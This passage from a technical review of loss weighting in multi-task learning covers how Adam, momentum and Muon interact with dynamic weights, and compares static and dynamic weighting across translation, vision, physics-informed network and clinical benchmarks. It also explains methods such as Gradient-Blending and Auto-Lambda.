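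Liu and colleagues proved that a reversal is possible exactly when the ratio of the largest divisor to the smallest is at least the ratio of gains to losses. In this example, the ratio of gains to losses is 1.17 for PCGrad's update, 2.7 for Nash-MTL's and about 18 for MGDA's, so a reversal of MGDA's update requires the largest difference between divisors. Liu and colleagues note that Adam's divisors often differ by several orders of magnitude in trained networks. Such differences make a reversal possible, but it happens only if the large divisors fall on the parameters where the objective and the update agree, as the paper demonstrates in a two-parameter problem.

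### A repair and its gains

Their fix, MAdam, stores the weights and the gradient statistics separately. For each pair of objectives, it keeps a running average of the product of their unweighted gradients. At each step it combines these averages using the current weights to get an up-to-date average square. It divides the update by the square root of this average and passes the result to Adam. Adam's own average square then stays close to 1, so its division has little further effect.

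MAdam computes gradients for only one randomly chosen pair of objectives per step, so it needs two extra backward passes however many objectives there are. On the robot-arm problem with seven torques, this made each step 12% to 19% slower. The main drawback is memory use, because the number of stored averages grows with the square of the number of objectives, from 3 for two objectives to 820 for 40. Each average is as large as the shared part of the network.

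On the robot arm, MAdam cut the average error with equal weights from 10.99 to 10.00. On images of two overlapping digits, it raised average accuracy from 94.1% to 95.1% both with equal weights and with CAGrad. On indoor scenes, it did better on eight of nine measures with equal weights, but with uncertainty weighting it did worse on seven of nine, mostly by small margins.

The gains with equal weights don't fit the explanation well. When the weights never change, there are no old values to blend, and under the paper's approximations MAdam and ordinary Adam take the same step. But on the overlapping digits, equal weights gained as much from MAdam as most of the dynamic methods did. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from something else, such as scaling the gradient before Adam averages it.

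Results with rapidly changing weights further support the explanation. PaLoRA draws new random weights at every step so that one model can offer many trade-offs. Its average error on the robot arm was 16.6 with Adam and 13.9 with MAdam, a larger relative improvement than with equal weights, though the results varied a lot between runs.

### Momentum dilutes the balanced direction

The other running average, the momentum, can delay PCGrad's corrections because each new update makes up only 10% of it. Suppose the old momentum is (9.4, 0.8) and PCGrad now supplies (6.4, 5.6). The new momentum is (9.1, 1.3), which before any scaling raises the depth loss by 4.4, although PCGrad's own update would have lowered it. The momentum soon matches PCGrad's update if the gradients are steady, but much of each correction arrives late if they keep changing.

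Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, measured this on street scenes with FairGrad, a method that generalizes Nash-MTL. FairGrad's own direction agreed with the gradients of both tasks. The momentum agreed less with each gradient, but about equally with both. They conclude that such methods balance the tasks over many steps rather than at each one.

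Turning momentum off does not reliably solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared the default momentum with three lower settings for MGDA, CAGrad, Nash-MTL and FairGrad on street scenes. With Adam, all four methods did somewhat better without momentum, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, but some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Lowering momentum without removing it sometimes made results worse. They also tried Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales each matrix of parameters as a whole. When they removed momentum, CAGrad with Muon went from 2% better than separate networks to 121% worse. Momentum also averages out noise from batch to batch, and Muon amplifies whatever noise remains.

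Their alternative, APT, adjusts momentum according to how much the balanced update changes. Momentum keeps 90% of its old value if two successive updates point the same way, 50% if they are perpendicular, and 10% if they are opposite. Zhou and colleagues added APT to CAGrad, FAMO and FairGrad on four datasets, and average results improved in 9 of the 12 combinations. With APT, the gap by which FairGrad trailed separate networks fell from 5.2% to 2.2% on street scenes but rose from 58% to 65% on the molecule data.

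Muon also does some balancing, because it breaks an update into separate directions and gives them all about the same strength. If a strong objective mainly drives a direction of strength 10 and a weak objective mainly drives one of strength 1, both directions have strength 1 after Muon's rescaling. Zhou and colleagues proved that this narrows the gap between a strong and a weak objective, assuming that neither objective conflicts with any of these directions.

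Even with static weights, the influence of each objective can shift under Adam. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Zheng and Song, 2026) studied networks that solve physical equations, where one loss measures how badly the network violates the equation and another how badly it violates the boundary conditions. Zheng and Song gave both losses a weight of 1 and measured each one's share of Adam's steps over 10,000 iterations. The shares shifted smoothly at first, then spiked at intervals, and finally one objective dominated almost all the time. Their analysis of the smooth phase traces the shifts partly to Adam's running average of squared gradients, which both objectives share.

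AdaTask, an earlier method, removes this link by running a separate copy of Adam for each objective and adding up the steps. In the example with steady gradients, the class objective's step would be (1, 0) and the depth objective's (−1, 1). Their sum, (0, 1), lowers the depth loss by 0.8 but leaves the class loss unchanged, so separate scaling doesn't guarantee that every objective improves. Zheng and Song instead use separate average squares to adjust the gradients, then pass the adjusted gradients to a single Adam. On four kinds of equation, this gave more accurate solutions than AdaTask with about the same amount of computation.

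## Static and dynamic weights compared in experiments

Papers that introduce a dynamic method usually compare it with equal weights, which are static and untuned. A stricter test compares it with the best static weights a search can find. Dynamic weights often outperform equal weights but seldom outperform the best static weights by much.

### Translation models and a sweep of static weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran the stricter test in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into French and one other language. French had about 41 million training examples, and the other language was Chinese (26 million), German (4.5 million) or Romanian (610,000).

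For the static weights, Xin and colleagues sampled French at nine rates from 10% to 90% of the training data. They tried six learning rates with each, which made 54 models per language pair. The dynamic methods were MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad, random weights and IMTL, which picks weights so that the update makes the same angle with every task's gradient. All models trained with the same batch size and for the same number of steps. Xin and colleagues chose a small network so that the languages would compete for capacity, giving the dynamic methods a problem to solve.

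On a plot of the two losses, the best static models formed a curve along which the French loss fell as the Chinese loss rose. The dynamic methods fell on the same curve, so some static weights could match each of them. The results for German showed the same pattern. In most runs the dynamic weights barely changed during training, so these methods were effectively static.

With Romanian and French, the training losses still formed a trade-off curve, but on held-out sentences the same static weights, 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French, gave the best result in both languages. The dynamic methods settled near equal weights and did clearly worse. With batches of 1,024 examples, a full run at these static weights goes through the Romanian data about 200 times and the French data about 7 times. An equal split would repeat the Romanian data about 330 times. Xin and colleagues conclude that performance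 depended mainly on how much regularization the small Romanian dataset received. The dynamic methods they tested use either signals from the training batches or no signal, so they cannot detect when the model has started to overfit one language.

Computing a gradient for each task also slowed training, which ran at 11.5 steps per second with static weights and 4.8 with MGDA. A network with four times as many layers and static weights ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved the whole trade-off curve. An engineer with enough time to train with MGDA could therefore get better results by using that time to train a larger network with static weights.

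### How a coarse search can produce a winner

Xin and colleagues also examined how the choice of learning rates can skew a comparison. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Another team might try 0.004, 0.04 and 0.4. Xin and colleagues simulated nine such searches and recorded the best result of each. These results varied 6 to 7 times as much as results from rerunning the best learning rate with different random seeds.

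A paper that reports five seeds can show narrow error bars around a result that depends mostly on which three learning rates the experiment included. If the new method's grid includes a good learning rate and the baseline's grid does not, the new method seems better.

Published results for the celebrity faces fit this explanation. Across five papers, the average error of MGDA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. When Xin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method, static weights had a test error of 9.23%, PCGrad 9.35% and MGDA 9.53%. Many of the published figures were closer to the team's validation errors, which were up to half a percentage point lower than its test errors because the team had also used the validation images to decide when to stop training.

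The ranking of methods also depends on the final score. On French and Chinese, MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score but lost to both when the languages counted equally, because the methods had reached different points on the same trade-off curve.

### Equal weights with more regularization

In the same year, Kurin and colleagues made the bolder claim that even equal weights do as well as the dynamic methods if the network has enough regularization. They tested this on four benchmarks: pairs of overlapping digits, celebrity faces, street scenes, and simulated robot tasks. They tuned weight decay separately for each method on faces and street scenes, used dropout, and kept the model from the epoch with the best validation score. No method consistently beat equal weights.

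The robot tasks are the most informative, because Yu and colleagues had reported a large advantage for PCGrad there. Kurin and colleagues made three changes common in training a robot on a single task. They enlarged the store of past experience the network learns from, penalized large parameters, and rescaled the rewards when drawing them from the store instead of when saving them. Equal weights then did about as well as PCGrad on ten tasks. On fifty tasks PCGrad had a slightly higher average, but the difference was not significant.

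The table shows training time as a multiple of the time with equal weights. GradDrop randomly discards parts of the tasks' gradients where their signs conflict.

| Benchmark | Objectives | PCGrad | MGDA and GradDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Faces | 40 | about 35 | 1.05 to 2.4 |
| Robot tasks | 50 | more than 11 | more than 11 |

One run on fifty robot tasks took about 15 hours with equal weights and more than a week with any of these three methods. MGDA and GradDrop add little computation on the face images because they use gradients at the encoder's output, which is small in that network.

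The evidence for "no difference" is limited. The faces experiment had three runs per method, too few to rule out a modest advantage. On street scenes, Kurin and colleagues could pick a different epoch for each measure, so the best class labels and the best depth estimates might come from two versions of the network, while a car running a single network would have to use one version for both.

This may be why the two 2022 papers disagree about street scenes. The class loss there is about ten times the depth loss, yet Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were good enough. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave the class loss less than 20% of the total weight. Both papers found that the dynamic methods did not beat static weights. Kurin and colleagues suspect that dynamic methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, and an experiment without other regularization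 supported this.

### Harder problems

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, argued that the earlier tests were too easy. When two tasks have the same kind of loss, similar labels and similar learning speeds, their gradients have similar norms, and most dynamic methods should settle on equal weights. They tested this by training networks either to identify two overlapping digits or to reconstruct both. All the dynamic methods did about as well as equal weights, and most of their weights stayed near 0.5. Translation into two languages is a similar case, so the weights in Xin and colleagues' experiment may have barely moved because of the choice of tasks.

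The network then learned two unlike tasks, naming one digit and redrawing the other. With equal weights, naming was 1% worse than in a separate network and redrawing was 17% worse. Most of the newer dynamic methods reduced the average drop in performance from 9% to between 2% and 4%, but uncertainty weighting increased it to 14%.

Gama and Grassi compared equal weights with IMTL on street scenes, making the problem harder in steps. The two did about equally well at labeling seven classes and estimating depth, even in a smaller network. A gap appeared when they added a third task, separating individual objects, and widened when they raised the number of classes from 7 to 19. On the molecule data, with 11 properties, the network with equal weights did 136% worse than separate networks, while Nash-MTL did 54% worse. Auto-Lambda, which sets weights by held-out performance, did worse than equal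 weights, at 187%.

They link these results to interference between gradients. The average cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the mean gradient was about 0.7 where equal weights performed about as well as dynamic ones, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules. Much of this pattern may come from the number of tasks, since perpendicular gradients of equal length would give 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for eleven.

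Their last experiment tested whether the dynamic weights needed to change during training. They took the weights from a run with a dynamic method, smoothed them over the epochs, and trained a new network with the final values held fixed. The new network nearly matched the dynamic method on all three datasets. In the original runs, the weights had drifted towards stable values late in training.

Static weights were less reliable on the molecules, though. Weights copied from the run with the best learning rate gave results 50% to 95% worse than separate networks, depending on the run. Gama and Grassi used weights from a run with a lower learning rate for their main comparison, which favours static weights. Copying shows that good static weights exist, but finding them this way requires a dynamic run first.

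### Gradient norms in place of a search

Guo and colleagues compared twelve methods against equal weights and a grid search. They used indoor scenes with four tasks and PASCAL-Context, a set of everyday photographs, with five. Imbalance in their networks correlated with the norms of the tasks' gradients, not the angles between them. In the indoor networks that performed well, each task's gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the sum of all four, the value that perpendicular gradients of equal length would have.

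They turned this into a simple dynamic rule called AvgNorm. At each step, the weight of a task is the norm of the summed gradient divided by the norm of that task's own gradient:

wᵢ = ‖g₁ + … + gₙ‖ / ‖gᵢ‖

In the running example, g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), and their sum has a norm of 9.43. Weights of 0.94 and 9.43 give both weighted gradients this same norm. The class weight is again a tenth of the depth weight. Measuring the gradients only at the last shared layer was enough, which reduces computation.

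AvgNorm did slightly better than grid search on both datasets, by 0.5 points on indoor scenes and 0.3 on everyday photographs. Its average weights also resembled those from grid search. On indoor scenes, grid search gave edge detection 50 times the weight of pixel labels, and AvgNorm gave it about 93 times. Guo and colleagues point out that grid search cannot find weights outside its range, so a wider grid might have closed the gap.

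The next table combines their results with those of Gama and Grassi. It shows the average change in performance compared with separate networks. The static weights come from grid search in the first two rows and from a dynamic run in the others. The last column leaves out AvgNorm and a method that copies the features of separately trained networks.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Static weights | Best dynamic method |
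|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, 4 tasks | −2.9% | −0.2% | +0.6% |
| Everyday photographs, 5 tasks | −4.0% | −2.6% | −2.4% |
| Digits, naming and redrawing | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, 3 tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules, 11 properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Static weights achieved at least 79% of the best dynamic method's gain over equal weights. The dynamic method in the last column also has an advantage, because it was chosen from several by its final score. Of the methods Guo and colleagues took from earlier work that change only weights or gradients, only Nash-MTL beat grid search on both datasets. On the photographs, MGDA was 7.2% worse than separate networks and well behind equal weights.

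Much of the dispute therefore comes from the choice of baseline. Xin and colleagues say that dynamic methods reach no trade-off that static weights cannot, and the table mostly supports this. It also supports Gama and Grassi's claim that dynamic methods beat equal weights when the tasks are unlike each other. The table gives the least support to the claim that equal weights are good enough in general. Equal weighting leaves the most important setting of static weights untuned, and tuning the learning rate or dropout only partly makes up for that.

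Losses still need balancing when training starts from a strong pretrained network. Guo and colleagues tried seven sets of pretrained parameters on both datasets. In all 14 cases, weights found by grid search beat equal weights, but separate networks beat both.

### Physics-informed networks

The strongest case for dynamic weights comes from physics-informed neural networks, the equation-solving networks that Zheng and Song studied. For example, a network that models heat in a metal rod takes a position and a time and outputs a temperature. It has separate losses for the equation, the ends of the rod and the starting time, and it can train without any measured temperatures.

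Static weights are harder to use in physics-informed neural networks because the losses come from different equations in different units and can differ by many orders of magnitude. There is also usually no validation set. *Quantum-Enhanced Convergence of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that tuning fixed weights is impractical because it would require knowing the true solution. In its experiments, setting each weight to 1 divided by the loss's gradient norm came close to the best fixed weights.

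*A Systematic Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Network Architectures* (Pankaczy and Tetsassi Feugmo, 2026) tested an extreme case, the movement of charged particles in a lithium cell. One equation multiplies the curvature of the voltage by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a large error in the voltage hardly changes the loss. They trained eleven kinds of network ten times each. The baseline gave every loss a weight of 1.

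The most accurate setup used neural tangent kernel weighting, a dynamic method that tries to make all the losses fall at the same relative speed. For each loss L, it computes

K = ‖∇√L‖² = ‖∇L‖² / (4L)

Under gradient descent on a loss L alone, L falls at a rate of 4K times its current value. A loss with a small K therefore improves slowly, so the method gives it more weight. Typical errors were 0.0006 to 0.0007 for the particle concentrations and 0.0011 for the voltage, on scales where the starting concentration is 1. Errors across all the setups ranged from about 0.01 down to these values. A faster dynamic method had errors within 10% of these for the concentrations and 24% for the voltage, and saved about 3.2 hours per run.

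These results show that dynamic weights work where equal weights would be a poor choice, but the benchmark did not include tuned static weights. The reference solution's grid spacing is nearly 90 times the thickness of the charged layer at each electrode, so the errors are a poor measure of accuracy inside that layer.

*Physics-Informed Neural Network Approaches for Sparse Data Flow Reconstruction* (2025) reconstructs a fluid's motion from a few measurements. Dynamic weights based on gradient statistics gave a lower error than hand-tuned fixed weights. The comparison depends on how thorough the manual search was, just as it does for images.

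Dynamic weights cannot repair every imbalance. In *Inherent Failure Modes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Buoyancy-Driven Flow*, Chand, Peyvan and Luo (2026) modelled air in a square box with one hot wall and one cold wall. They wrote the same equations in two systems of units. The term for rising warm air had a coefficient between 710 and 71,000 in one system, depending on how strongly the heat drove the flow, and always 1 in the other. Both versions used the same networks, random seed and fixed loss weights.

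With a coefficient of 1, the predicted heat transfer was within 1.1% of that of a conventional simulation for the two weaker flows and off by 11.5% for the strongest. With the large coefficient, the errors were 157% to 650% for the weaker flows, and training broke down completely for the strongest. Dynamic weights based on gradient norms did not recover an accurate solution. The large coefficient multiplies only one term of an equation, and a loss weight cannot change the balance among the terms because it multiplies the whole equation.

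Choosing good units is a way of balancing the losses that adds no computation during training. Consistent with this, *OpenPINN/PINO* (2026), a description of open software for such networks, notes that fixed weights remain the default baseline on well-scaled problems.

Dynamic weights also have settings to choose. *Overcoming the Limits of Finite Difference Method* (2026), which models heat flow, kept its dynamic weights within hand-set limits to prevent instability. The weight on the equation had to stay between 50 and 500 in one dimension and between 25 and 750 in three. These limits determine much of the balance between the objectives.

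### Applied comparisons from 2026

Recent applied work gives mixed results. Peché, Tsishurou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning*, trained one network on 2.18 million battles from the game World of Tanks. The network made ten predictions about a tank. Five were yes-or-no, such as whether it would survive, and five were numeric, such as its future health. The table gives averages over three runs. The score for yes-or-no predictions is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

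| Method | Yes-or-no score (higher is better) | Error on numbers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.777 | 0.226 |
| Equal weights | 0.803 | 0.216 |
| Random weights | 0.772 | 0.221 |
| FAMO | 0.708 | 0.220 |
| PCGrad | 0.804 | 0.216 |

PCGrad's lead over equal weights is tiny, and Peché and colleagues ran no significance tests. PCGrad took 4 hours 35 minutes to train, compared with 1 hour 36 minutes for equal weights and 2 hours 27 minutes for all ten separate networks.

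FAMO did badly because it divides each weight by the size of the loss. In the separate networks, the loss was 0.0135 for a tank's position and 0.59 for its survival, so this division alone gives position about 44 times the weight of survival. Even with the extra weight, the average error on numbers was no lower than with equal weights. The design also helped equal weights a little, because training stopped according to the plain average of the validation losses, and equal weights minimize that same average on the training data.

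Ramachandran, Paula and colleagues (2026), in *Neptuna*, trained networks to predict how shock waves break up bubbles and droplets. They compared plain squared error with a combined loss that had added terms for sharp boundaries and correct local structure, weighted dynamically by either GradNorm or SoftAdapt. SoftAdapt gave the most consistent improvements and needed almost no extra computation. But they did not test the combined loss with fixed weights, so the gains may come from the added terms rather than the changing weights.

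Vali Zadeh and Tomforde compared tuned static weights with uncertainty weighting and dynamic weight averaging for a network that identifies both the species and the call type in bird recordings. Based on earlier validation tests, they gave the species loss a static weight of 1 and the call-type loss a static weight of 17. They ran the comparison on four pretrained networks, each adapted in three ways, with three runs per setup.

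At least one of the two dynamic methods beat the static weights on species in all 12 combinations, and on call type in 7. The largest gain on species was from 0.416 to 0.464, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Testing two dynamic methods gave them an extra chance to beat the static weights in each combination, and many of the differences were under 0.01.

The gains may not come from changing the weights during training. Dynamic weight averaging usually stays close to equal weights. When Vali Zadeh and Tomforde trained the whole network, it beat the 17-to-1 weights on species for all four networks and on call type for three. This suggests that 17 was too high for these setups and that a static weight near 1 might have done as well, though they did not test one.

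The setups in which Vali Zadeh and Tomforde trained only the final layer serve as a check, because the two tasks then share no trainable parameters and the weights cannot trade one task against the other. All the methods scored almost the same in these setups. GradNorm did poorly on species, but it needed so much memory that Vali Zadeh and Tomforde cut its batches from 128 recordings to 8, so its results reflect the smaller batches as well as the weighting.

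## Objectives that overfit at different speeds

Early stopping picks one point at which to stop training, but the objectives in a joint model can reach their best held-out results at different times. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, met this problem with records of 42,276 stays in intensive care. They trained one network to make four predictions from the same measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure:

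- whether the patient would die in hospital, judged from the first 48 hours (17,903 training examples)
- whether the patient would die within the next 24 hours, predicted every hour (2.9 million)
- how much longer the stay would last, also predicted every hour (2.9 million)
- which of 25 medical conditions the patient had (35,621)

The network converged on and then overfitted the four objectives at very different rates. Validation results worsened fastest for the two predictions of death.

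The number of examples doesn't fully explain this, because the hourly prediction of death has 2.9 million. But each patient contributes many of those hours, and neighbouring hours are much alike. Only about 2% of the hours have a positive label, and each death supplies at most 24 of those, so the training data contain only a few thousand distinct deaths. Difficulty also matters, since even small networks overfitted the two predictions of death, while the other two objectives were harder and needed larger networks. Noisy labels can also make overfitting start earlier. Once the network has learned the real pattern, it can reduce the training loss further only by memorizing the wrong labels.

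A single stopping point then has to be a compromise, and the compromise depends on how the losses are added up. Suppose the street-scene network has these validation losses (the numbers are made up):

| Epoch | Class loss | Depth loss, in metres | Sum | Sum with depth in tenths of a metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 3.90 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 4.65 |

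Depth prediction has its lowest held-out loss at epoch 20, and class-label prediction at epoch 60. The sum of the two losses is lowest at epoch 40, which is best for neither task. Measuring depth in a different unit rescales its loss and moves the lowest sum to epoch 20, even though the networks are the same.

Harutyunyan and colleagues instead chose the best epoch separately for each objective, as Caruana had recommended in the 1990s. This can mean storing and running four networks, which gives up much of the saving from joint training.

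They also tried five sets of static weights. One set made the four weighted losses about equal, which is also the purpose of the 1/L rule, and gave the prediction of death in hospital a weight of 2.5. They chose three others based on how fast each objective learned. Their best joint networks all used one of two of these three sets, which gave that prediction a weight of 0.2 or 0.1. The weight on the 25 conditions was 1 in every set. Balancing the losses therefore gave the prediction of death, which overfitted quickly, at least 12 times the weight that worked best. Five sets is a coarse search, and the better weights reduced the problem but did not remove it.

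### The overfitting-to-generalization ratio

Gradient-Blending computes weights from how fast each objective overfits. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, developed it after finding that adding sound made their video classifier worse. They trained networks on Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos showing 400 kinds of human action. A network that used only the pictures classified 72.6% of the videos correctly, while one that used pictures and sound reached 71.7%, although it could have matched the first by ignoring the sound. The combined network had a lower training error but a higher validation error, so it was overfitting. When they trained on each input separately, the sound network overfitted more than the picture network.

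Wang and colleagues turned the single task of naming the action into three objectives by giving the network three classifiers. One uses only the picture features, one only the sound features, and one both. Each has its own loss, and a weighted sum combines the three losses.

They then measured what each objective gains from a stretch of training. Let G be the amount by which the validation loss falls between two checkpoints, and O the amount by which the generalization gap grows. The overfitting-to-generalization ratio is

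|O / G|

A low ratio means that most of what the network learned also holds on new data. Here is an example with made-up losses:

| Objective | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap | G | O | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.1 → 1.7 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sound | 3.4 → 2.8 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Both training losses fell by 0.6. The fall in training loss always equals G plus O, so on its own it can't show how much of the progress generalized.

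### Why the weight is G divided by O squared

Gradient-Blending looks for the weights that make the expected square of the ratio as small as possible for the combined step. Suppose the objectives overfit independently of each other. The squares of their overfitting then add up, so with weights w₁ and w₂ the combined step has

- squared overfitting of w₁²O₁² + w₂²O₂²
- a gain on new data of w₁G₁ + w₂G₂

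Doubling both weights leaves the ratio unchanged, so it is enough to hold the gain constant and minimize the overfitting. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one objective to the other can't help. This requires wᵢOᵢ²/Gᵢ to be the same for every objective, which gives the rule

wᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / Oᵢ²

In the example, the pictures get 0.4/0.04 = 10 and the sound gets 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.96 and 0.04. With these weights, the ratio for the combined step is just under 0.5, slightly better than for the pictures alone. Equal weights would give 1.08. Statisticians use a similar rule to average several measurements of the same quantity, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

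The independence assumption fails if two classifiers memorize the same videos, though Wang and colleagues say the overlap was often small in informal experiments. The formula gives a very large weight if O is close to zero, as it can be for a network that has barely started learning. If the validation loss rises, G and the weight are both negative, and training would push the network to get worse at that objective.

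### What the weights did on Kinetics

To estimate G and O, Wang and colleagues held out 8% of the Kinetics training videos. They trained each of the three classifiers separately for a number of epochs, starting from the current state of the network, and measured the losses. The offline version of the method does this once, over the full length of training, and then trains the network with the resulting static weights. The online version recomputes the weights after the first 10 epochs and every 5 epochs after that.

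| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pictures only | 72.6% |
| Pictures and sound, one loss | 71.7% |
| Pictures and sound, one loss, with dropout | 72.9% |
| Three losses with equal weights | 70.8% |
| Gradient-Blending, weights computed once | 74.7% |
| Gradient-Blending, weights recomputed | 75.8% |

The extra classifiers did not help by themselves, since the network with equal weights did worst. The static weights, computed once, were 0.63 for pictures, 0.01 for sound and 0.36 for the two together. Early stopping didn't solve the problem either, because it tended to end training before the network had learned enough from the pictures.

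Static weights account for 3.0 of the 4.1 points that the online version gained over ordinary joint training. Recomputing the weights during training added the other 1.1 points, but it requires training three more networks alongside the main one. A small subset of the data can be enough for the estimates. Around epoch 20, nearly all the online weight went to the joint classifier, and later most of it went back to the pictures.

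The benefit varied between datasets. On a set of sports videos, Gradient-Blending reached 62.8%, compared with 62.7% for the pictures alone and 60.2% for ordinary joint training. On a set of sound events, where both inputs were useful, it assigned weights of 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38 and did about as well as equal weights.

### Weights that reward memorizing

Most of the dynamic methods described so far use only training losses or training gradients. Applied to the picture and sound example, they give very different weights from Gradient-Blending:

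| Rule | Pictures | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/L, using the latest training loss | 67% | 33% |
| Dynamic weight averaging, temperature 2 | 48% | 52% |
| G/O² | 96% | 4% |

The difference between fixed weights and the 1/L rule grows once the network has memorized an objective. Suppose one objective has a training loss of 0.01 and a validation loss of 0.9, while another has a training loss of 0.5 and a validation loss of 0.6. The 1/L rule, which follows from treating a large loss as a sign of noise, gives the memorized objective 98% of the weight. With fixed weights, that objective's influence would fade, because the gradient of a cross-entropy loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss once the network is confident and correct. Dividing by the loss cancels that fading, so the network keeps memorizing at nearly full strength.

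Wang and colleagues also tried learning the weights by gradient descent along with the network's other parameters, but the results were similar to ordinary joint training. The weights shifted towards the joint classifier, which had the lowest training loss, because the training loss doesn't penalize overfitting.

### Should a poor result raise the weight or lower it?

Gradient-Blending lowers the weight of an objective that overfits. Other methods raise the weight of any objective that does badly on held-out data. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdNanny*, used one of these to fine-tune a language model with 671 billion parameters for Microsoft's advertising business. The model's tasks include judging whether an advertisement suits a search or a user, and writing searches that an advertisement should match. At each checkpoint, every task gets a validation score M between 0 and 1, and its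 next weight is proportional to

(1 − M)^α

where α is at least 1. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and α = 1, the weaker task gets 80% of the weight. With α = 2 it gets 94%.

Whether extra weight helps depends on why the score is low. If the model scores 0.62 on its training examples and 0.60 on new ones, it may not have learned the task yet, and more weight could help. If it scores 0.98 on the training examples and 0.60 on new ones, it has memorized them. Extra weight then pushes it to fit the same examples more closely and takes weight from tasks it can still learn. The validation score is 0.60 in both cases, so a rule that uses only this score treats them alike. G/O² differs between the two cases, because an objective the model is still learning has a falling validation loss and a small gap.

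Noisy labels cause the same problem here as in dynamic weight averaging. A task on which no model could score above 0.7 keeps a large weight after it has reached that limit. *When Multi-Task Learning Meets Partial Supervision* (Fontana, Spratling and Shi, 2023) describes a method that instead compares each task's score with its own target. It uses (t − c)/t, where t is the target and c is the current score, to decide which tasks to train on next. At a score of 0.7, a task gets a value of 0 if its target is 0.7 and 0.26 if its target is 0.95. Someone still has to choose the targets, and the score of a separately trained model is an obvious candidate.

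AdNanny also weights individual examples. It compares the model's perplexity on an example at two successive checkpoints, gives less weight to examples on which perplexity fell a lot, and keeps the weights within limits. An example with a wrong label may show little progress for a long time, so this rule can raise the weight of examples the model should not memorize.

On six test sets, AdNanny's balanced accuracy at spotting clearly unsuitable advertisements was 2 to 10 points higher than GPT-4o's. But the experiments compare it with GPT-4o and the model it started from, not with a version trained on fixed loss weights, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

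### Choosing weights by looking one step ahead

Auto-Lambda adjusts the weights according to how they affect a loss on other data. Liu, James and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-Lambda*, describe a training step that works like this:

1. Take a trial step on the weighted training loss.
2. Measure the validation loss of the objectives that matter, called the primary tasks, and find its gradient.
3. Change each weight in the direction that would have made this validation loss lower.
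4. Return to the starting point and take the real step with the new weights.

For a trial step with learning rate a, the validation loss changes with the weight of objective i at the rate

−a × (gᵢ · v)

where gᵢ is that objective's training gradient and v is the validation gradient after the trial step. A weight therefore rises if its objective's gradient agrees with v, and falls if the two conflict. Computing this exactly would require second derivatives. Liu and colleagues avoid them by shifting the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along v and comparing the training losses at the two points.

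Suppose the validation gradients are about the same as the earlier gradients, (10, 0) for the class loss and (−0.6, 0.8) for depth. If depth is the only primary task, the inner products with v are −6 for the class objective and 1 for depth, so the class weight falls and the depth weight rises. If both tasks are primary, v is their sum, (9.4, 0.8), and the inner products are 94 and −5. Now the class weight rises and the depth weight falls, because the validation losses are added without weights and the class loss has the longer gradient. Auto-Lambda therefore needs sensible units for its validation losses. This may be one reason it did worse than equal weights in Gama and Grassi's test on 11 molecular properties with very different scales. Users can multiply the validation losses by constants, but choosing those constants is again a weighting problem.

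On indoor scenes, Auto-Lambda did 8.2% better than separate networks, compared with 6.5% for uncertainty weighting and 3.6% for equal weights. On street scenes, Auto-Lambda did 2.6% better and uncertainty weighting 0.9% better, while equal weights did 0.9% worse. The main baselines did not include tuned static weights.

Although the method refers to a validation loss, Liu and colleagues took the "validation" batches from the training set. They found that this gave similar weights to using separate data, and it leaves more examples to train on. But a network that has memorized the training set also has a low loss on those batches. The comparison can therefore show that a step on one batch hurts another, but detecting overfitting to the whole training set requires separate data.

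### Stopping one objective at a time

Another response is to stop training on each objective when it starts to overfit. Fontana and colleagues describe an early version from a network that located points on a face, such as the corners of the eyes, with the help of several extra tasks. The rule multiplies two numbers and stops an extra task when the product passes a threshold. The first number grows as the task's training loss levels off. The second is the difference between the current validation loss and the lowest training loss so far, divided by that training loss, so losses of 0.9 and 0.3 give 2. A learned measure of the task's importance makes this second number smaller for more useful tasks.

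Stopping is safe there because only the points on the face matter. When every objective matters, stopping one can make the network worse at it. The shared encoder keeps changing as it trains on the others, so the stopped objective's decoder, which no longer changes, receives features it wasn't trained on.

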